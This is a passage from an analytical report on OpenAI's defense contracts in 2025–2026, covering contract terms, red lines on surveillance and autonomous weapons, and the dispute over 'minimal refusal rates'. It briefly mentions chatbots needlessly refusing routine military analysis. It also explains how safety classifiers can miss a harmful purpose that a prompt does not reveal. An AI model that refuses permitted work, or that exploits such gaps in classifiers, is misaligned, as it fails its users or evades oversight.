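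That contrast has not held up. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal contract record last modified on 31 March 2026, still shows total obligations of about $2 million. The Pentagon had extended the contract by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The record may be incomplete, especially for secret work, and it contains at least one inconsistency. It lists Las Vegas as the place of performance, but its description puts the work mainly around Washington. Still, there is no public evidence that OpenAI has received close to $200 million under this contract.

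Press reports and official documents give several different dates for the contract, which fit together as follows:

| Date | What happened or was due |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | The CDAO awards OpenAI's contract |
| 14 July 2025 | The CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together |
| 15 June 2026 | Original end date in the contract record |
| July 2026 | Completion date the Pentagon estimated in its award notice |
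| 15 June 2027 | End date after the extension |

The July announcement caused some of the confusion because CDAO (2025) called all four "today's awards", each with a $200 million ceiling, although OpenAI's was already four weeks old. The announcement also made clear that OpenAI's position was not exclusive. Doug Matty, who led the office, said the technology would serve "our warfighting domain as well as intelligence, business, and enterprise information systems".

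The contract stayed open after July 2026, and the record lists its end date as June 2027. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have announced that the prototypes are finished or that a production contract has followed. Some of the work had already moved beyond prototypes by July 2026, as OpenAI had signed an amended agreement that February to run its models on classified networks.

### The released contract papers

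In September 2026, The Intercept published details from over 400 pages of contract papers, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

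The contracts also set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on Pentagon strategy, report on their models' performance and forecast where the technology was heading. Their engineers and policy experts would join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The stated hope was to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

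OpenAI's June 2025 announcement was accurate, but what it left out made it misleading. A reader would have expected OpenAI to help with health care and purchasing records, not to advise the Pentagon on strategy or receive briefings on its missions.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published extracts describe close cooperation, but they give weaker support for her account of what the systems are for, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck as well as an armed drone. The government redacted the descriptions of products it later added to the contracts, so the papers do not show whether she is right about their purpose.

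Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized the 2024 policy change and was now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to another clause, under which the companies would forecast the risks of future AI models for the Pentagon. She called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies, which know the most about their unreleased models. But they also want to sell those models to the Pentagon, so relying on their forecasts alone would be unwise.

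### The Cyber Command contract

Poulson, who writes the newsletter All-Source Intelligence, reported in March 2026 that US Cyber Command was paying OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training", presumably lessons for staff in using its tools. That was about 75 percent more than the CDAO had obligated under its $200 million contract, and Poulson called it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Hardly anyone had noticed the Cyber Command contract, partly because readers now needed a government login to see its entry.

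The contract drew attention to Paul Nakasone, the OpenAI director who led Cyber Command until early 2024. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest, and got no reply. No public evidence shows that Nakasone helped win the contract, and he had left the command before he joined OpenAI's board. However, OpenAI could easily have said whether he stayed out of it.

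Poulson also noted that the contract was active on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had promised not to use its services in intelligence agencies "like the NSA". Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict that promise. But the same officer leads Cyber Command and the NSA, and the promise is weaker if Cyber Command staff can use OpenAI's tools for work that also helps the NSA.

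### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where its personnel can use commercial AI models, on 9 December 2025. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would be added for unclassified work such as summarizing policy documents, drafting contract papers and preparing compliance checklists. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) argues that people who defend the country should have the best tools and that taking part would let the company help shape technical norms for government AI.

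OpenAI described GenAI.mil as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". Three million was roughly the number of people entitled to use it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reported just over one million actual users at the time.

More importantly, OpenAI said in the February post that its safeguards supported "all lawful uses". When it announced ChatGPT Gov and the CDAO contract, it had said that customers must follow its usage policies, but it did not repeat this in the post. The policies may still have applied, but a soldier reading the post would have concluded that the law was the only limit. Khlaaf had warned of something close to this in 2024.

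The service, named ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August 2026, almost two months later than an OpenAI official had predicted in June. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defense official who called preparing a model for GenAI.mil "arduous". As part of that work, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate computing environment, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. ChatGPT Mil can handle sensitive unclassified information at Impact Level 5, and OpenAI does not use the data to train its public or commercial models.

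By then GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users, who had signed up before ChatGPT arrived, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). xAI's Grok joined the same day as ChatGPT. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude but dropped it after Anthropic insisted on contractual limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

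Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT was poorly suited to combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. Those requirements limit its use on the battlefield, but staff at headquarters have fast connections and do much of the planning for a battle. One use OpenAI suggested was drafting transportation requirements for the combatant commands, which run US military operations. In a war, the cargo may include bombs, and OpenAI's rules had been unclear on that case since January 2024.

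### NATO's access to cyber models

OpenAI for Government started as a service for American agencies, but by March 2026 Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* was reporting on OpenAI's interest in the alliance. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced a collaboration with the NATO Communications and Information Agency that gives NATO's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models. The collaboration is part of Daybreak, a program that lets approved defenders use these models to look for security flaws and test repairs.

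OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* said NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the figure includes both the tokens the models read and those they write. AI agents reading through software can use tokens quickly, so the figure is a poor measure of how many flaws NATO has found. The NATO agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, said the agency was still learning about its own usage and the costs.

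Better evidence comes from the European Union. According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and all four now have published fixes. The agency also took part in a wider review of 27 software projects that used several companies' models. The projects' maintainers confirmed that 95 percent of the 88 problems reported to them were real.

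OpenAI has cited this kind of work since January 2024 to justify dealing with armed forces, and it fits the company's rules more easily than anything else OpenAI has sold them. But an AI agent that can find a flaw for a defender to repair can also find it for an attacker. At Crossed Swords, a NATO-linked exercise in Tallinn in early November, participants used Daybreak to build and run AI agents for "cyber operations", with an emphasis on human oversight.

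## The 2026 agreement for classified networks and its limits

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" of the models. Anthropic, whose Claude models already ran on classified networks, refused to drop its contractual bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a firm out of military contracts. Hours later OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified networks. Altman conceded the next day that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

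Hegseth had issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split over them. A judge in San Francisco overturned one on 27 August, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 on 25 September (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still expected a decision on the request in late November.

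OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Altman said he had moved quickly to calm the dispute. But the deal gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude, which weakened Anthropic's position.

### The red lines and how OpenAI says it enforces them

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines for the use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The company said it would enforce them through cloud-only deployment, its safety stack, security-cleared staff and the contract itself.

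Cloud-only deployment means the models run in data centers and not on "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which is true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. But a drone with a working link could take its targets from a model thousands of miles away. Keeping models in the cloud also does little to prevent surveillance, because analysts carry it out at their desks.

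The safety stack includes classifiers, programs that read users' prompts and block those that seem to cross a red line. OpenAI may also train the models to resist such requests. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, said Anthropic's classified models ran with reduced guardrails, which left its usage policies as the main protection. Tillipman (2026) writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the safety stack may be the most meaningful safeguard on offer, because it can stop a forbidden use before it happens. But a classifier can't detect a user's purpose if the prompt doesn't reveal it. For example, a list of phone numbers may not reveal whether the owners are American.

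Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, also asks what happens if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful use. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told staff he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them".

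The September appeals ruling makes OpenAI's position less secure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority treated Anthropic's ability to shape Claude's behavior through training as a security risk, even if its intentions were noble. OpenAI has the same ability with its own models and advertises it as a safeguard. The dissenting judge, Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

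OpenAI promised that its cleared engineers would help the government and that its cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". A contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, allows the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, to help military staff install and use the system. A separate section on "System Oversight" may let someone inspect or stop a use, but the government redacted all of it. The released papers on Google's and xAI's contracts have no such section, but the government has not yet released those companies' classified-network agreements.

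### The clauses on weapons

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but forbids using them to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also forbids using them to make other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules.

The clause is much narrower than the red line. It restricts the use of a particular weapon only if a law or policy requires human control of that weapon. The main policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons and leaves commanders and officials to decide what is appropriate. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called the company's apparent restrictions "window dressing" on a contract for all lawful purposes.

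Critics also pointed out that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. When a user on X asked which words in the contract ensured that, Mulligan cited the weapons clause and said OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the agreement's wording does not fix the law at a certain date. American courts normally read such phrases as meaning the law in force when the parties act. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks' contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court held that this included later statutes. Parties who want to fix the law at a certain date can write an explicit freezing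 clause, but OpenAI has not published one.

Howard and Versweyveld add that the government cannot sign away its power to make law. That argument seems weaker, because a promise not to use one company's product in a certain way leaves Congress free to pass any law. But they appear to be right about the wording, because the only date in the published weapons clause is in a sentence about testing, not in the words on human control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed that the Pentagon could change its weapons policies at will, but he thought the contract did seem to hold it to current interpretations of the surveillance laws.

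### Surveillance, bought data and the NSA

The original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws. These terms left a large gap for data that agencies buy without a warrant, as the NSA had done with Americans' browsing records. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that limits on such data had been a major obstacle in Anthropic's talks.

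Mulligan gave critics inconsistent answers. She told one that OpenAI could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets" and another that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyze such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* showed that the second answer was wrong, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data and its lawyers had approved the practice.

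On 2 March OpenAI announced new terms. Altman wrote in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Under the added text, the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The text also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including when it involves purchased personal data.

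The change is an improvement because the first version had no express limit on purchased data. Bullock called it significant on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" is a problem, however. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, the answer might include 300 Americans. The analyst was not trying to monitor them but would now have their names and connections. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection and have long treated it as lawful. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or sets rules for such results.

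OpenAI responds to doubts about surveillance by saying that the contract is only one layer of protection, alongside its safety stack and security-cleared staff. These safeguards could catch a crude request to track Americans. A request to map a foreign suspect's contacts is harder to catch, because that is ordinary intelligence work.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the contract contained this promise, because such a promise would keep the models out of intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his doubt is consistent with the published clauses, which do not include the promise. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were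 in place", so OpenAI does not regard the exclusion as permanent.

### The secret text and OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the full contract because it covers a classified system. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, said that only releasing the contract could settle what it means. Parts of the contract may well need to stay secret, but OpenAI published several clauses within a day, so the rules evidently allow some disclosure. Publishing the terms on oversight and termination would be more informative than another assurance from an executive.

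Those terms matter because OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Tillipman replies that the forbidden use would already have happened by then. When she wrote in March, she did not know what type of contract OpenAI had signed. The papers The Intercept obtained show that the classified deal amended the 2025 prototype contract, which was an "other transaction" agreement. Such agreements fall outside the law that normally governs contract disputes with the government, so OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated, and those are not public.

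### Dissent among OpenAI's staff

Around 70 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic by the night of the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026). Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it".

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned on 7 March. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) quotes her statement that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". Oreskovic (2026) quotes her as saying that AI has an important role in national security, so she did not oppose all military work. OpenAI stressed that she had managed hardware and operations in the robotics division but had not led the division. Her narrower role makes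 her departure less damaging to the company, but it does not address her complaint, which Altman had largely conceded by calling the deal rushed.

Altman's broader defense was that elected governments should decide how to use AI. He said the idea of AI companies behaving as if they were more powerful than the government "terrified" him. His argument is a good reason for OpenAI not to run military operations but a weaker one for accepting the Pentagon's terms, because turning down a contract does not stop the government from buying elsewhere. It is also hard to reconcile with having any red lines, which are limits a company sets on an elected government.

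### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The amended contract caused a second argument in September 2026, when The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described P00003, one of the contract documents the Pentagon had released to the news site. P00003 was an expanded version of the 2025 contract. Its list of OpenAI's duties included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates".

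A separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. It is unclear whether this was the version The Intercept received. The news site had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

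OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had rejected the phrase in a draft and had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". The Pentagon said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI's denial, the Pentagon's does not rule out an earlier contract that contained the phrase. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

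OpenAI's account is plausible, because agencies sometimes release the wrong file and a company could easily strike one phrase during negotiations. The lawyer's initial confirmation is evidence against it. The promised final document could settle the question, but neither side had produced it when The Intercept published. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, though its report is based on government documents.

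Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. One innocent reason to want such a model is that an ordinary chatbot may refuse to summarize a report on bomb damage, which is routine work for a military analyst. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The definition did not distinguish between needless refusals and refusals that protect a red line, so a model could have met it by dropping both kinds.

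### The National Security Principles

On 8 July 2026, Global Affairs published OpenAI's National Security Principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped with the process and that the company held listening sessions with staff. The principles also apply to the existing Pentagon agreement.

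OpenAI will not support four kinds of use:

- mass domestic surveillance, which includes unauthorized or unconstrained monitoring and retaliation against people for exercising their rights
- high-stakes decisions about a person's rights, liberty or safety without appropriate human judgment
- the use of force without such judgment
- evading the law or official oversight, including by helping to commit war crimes

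Under the principles, "appropriate human judgment" requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions under which a system operates, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. They do not have to approve each action. Their judgment must be "meaningful in practice", so a reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to question the system does not meet this standard.

These conditions could permit a weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself within limits an officer has set, but the red line rules out any use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the two are consistent, and they are in the sense that a company can promise the Pentagon's critics more than its general principles require. However, a future contract could follow the looser standard.

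In the principles, OpenAI also rejects a distinction between offense and defense, arguing that the same capability can serve either, depending on its purpose and context. Software that locates enemy radars, for example, can help pilots avoid them or help plan an invasion. The argument is sound, but with it OpenAI abandons the limit that executives cited in December 2024, when they told worried employees that the Anduril work was purely defensive.

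OpenAI compares its future decisions under the principles to case law, in which each ruling clarifies the next. It promises to share these precedents within the company, subject to secrecy rules, but not with the public.

In August OpenAI added a program to help official watchdogs examine governments' use of AI. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), the company promises $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products, along with trials of tools that let authorized reviewers trace how AI contributed to a decision. The watchdogs would keep control of their evidence and findings. Such tools could be useful, since a small inspector's office cannot read millions of prompts by hand. However, some of the money will be spent on OpenAI's own products, and the program gives watchdogs no new legal right to see the Pentagon's records.

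### A tool that ranks targets

Suppose the Pentagon wants a tool that reads intelligence reports and ranks buildings to bomb, with an officer approving each strike. This is close to current practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. OpenAI's successive rules would treat the tool roughly as follows:

| Rules | Is the tool allowed? | Reason |
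|---|---|---|
| Usage policy before 10 January 2024 | No | It is a "military and warfare" use that risks physical harm |
| January 2024 usage policy | Probably not | It helps to harm people, though OpenAI could argue that the officer does the harm |
| February 2026 contract | Yes, if the strikes are lawful | The officer's approval supplies any human control the law requires |
| National Security Principles | Perhaps | Targeting tools need "heightened scrutiny" but OpenAI does not rule them out |

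The last two differ most when the officer is short of time. In an eight-hour shift, the officer has 2.4 minutes per building if there are 200 to review, but only about 29 seconds if there are 1,000, barely enough to read a summary. The published contract terms set no minimum review time. Under the principles, OpenAI's reviewers would have good reason to reject the faster version, because an officer who cannot check the ranking approves it only as a formality.

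The safety stack could also block the tool. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Unless OpenAI changed the model's training or filters for the military, the Pentagon would therefore have a contractual right to a use that the software blocks. It is unclear from the published clauses whether the Pentagon could insist on that change.
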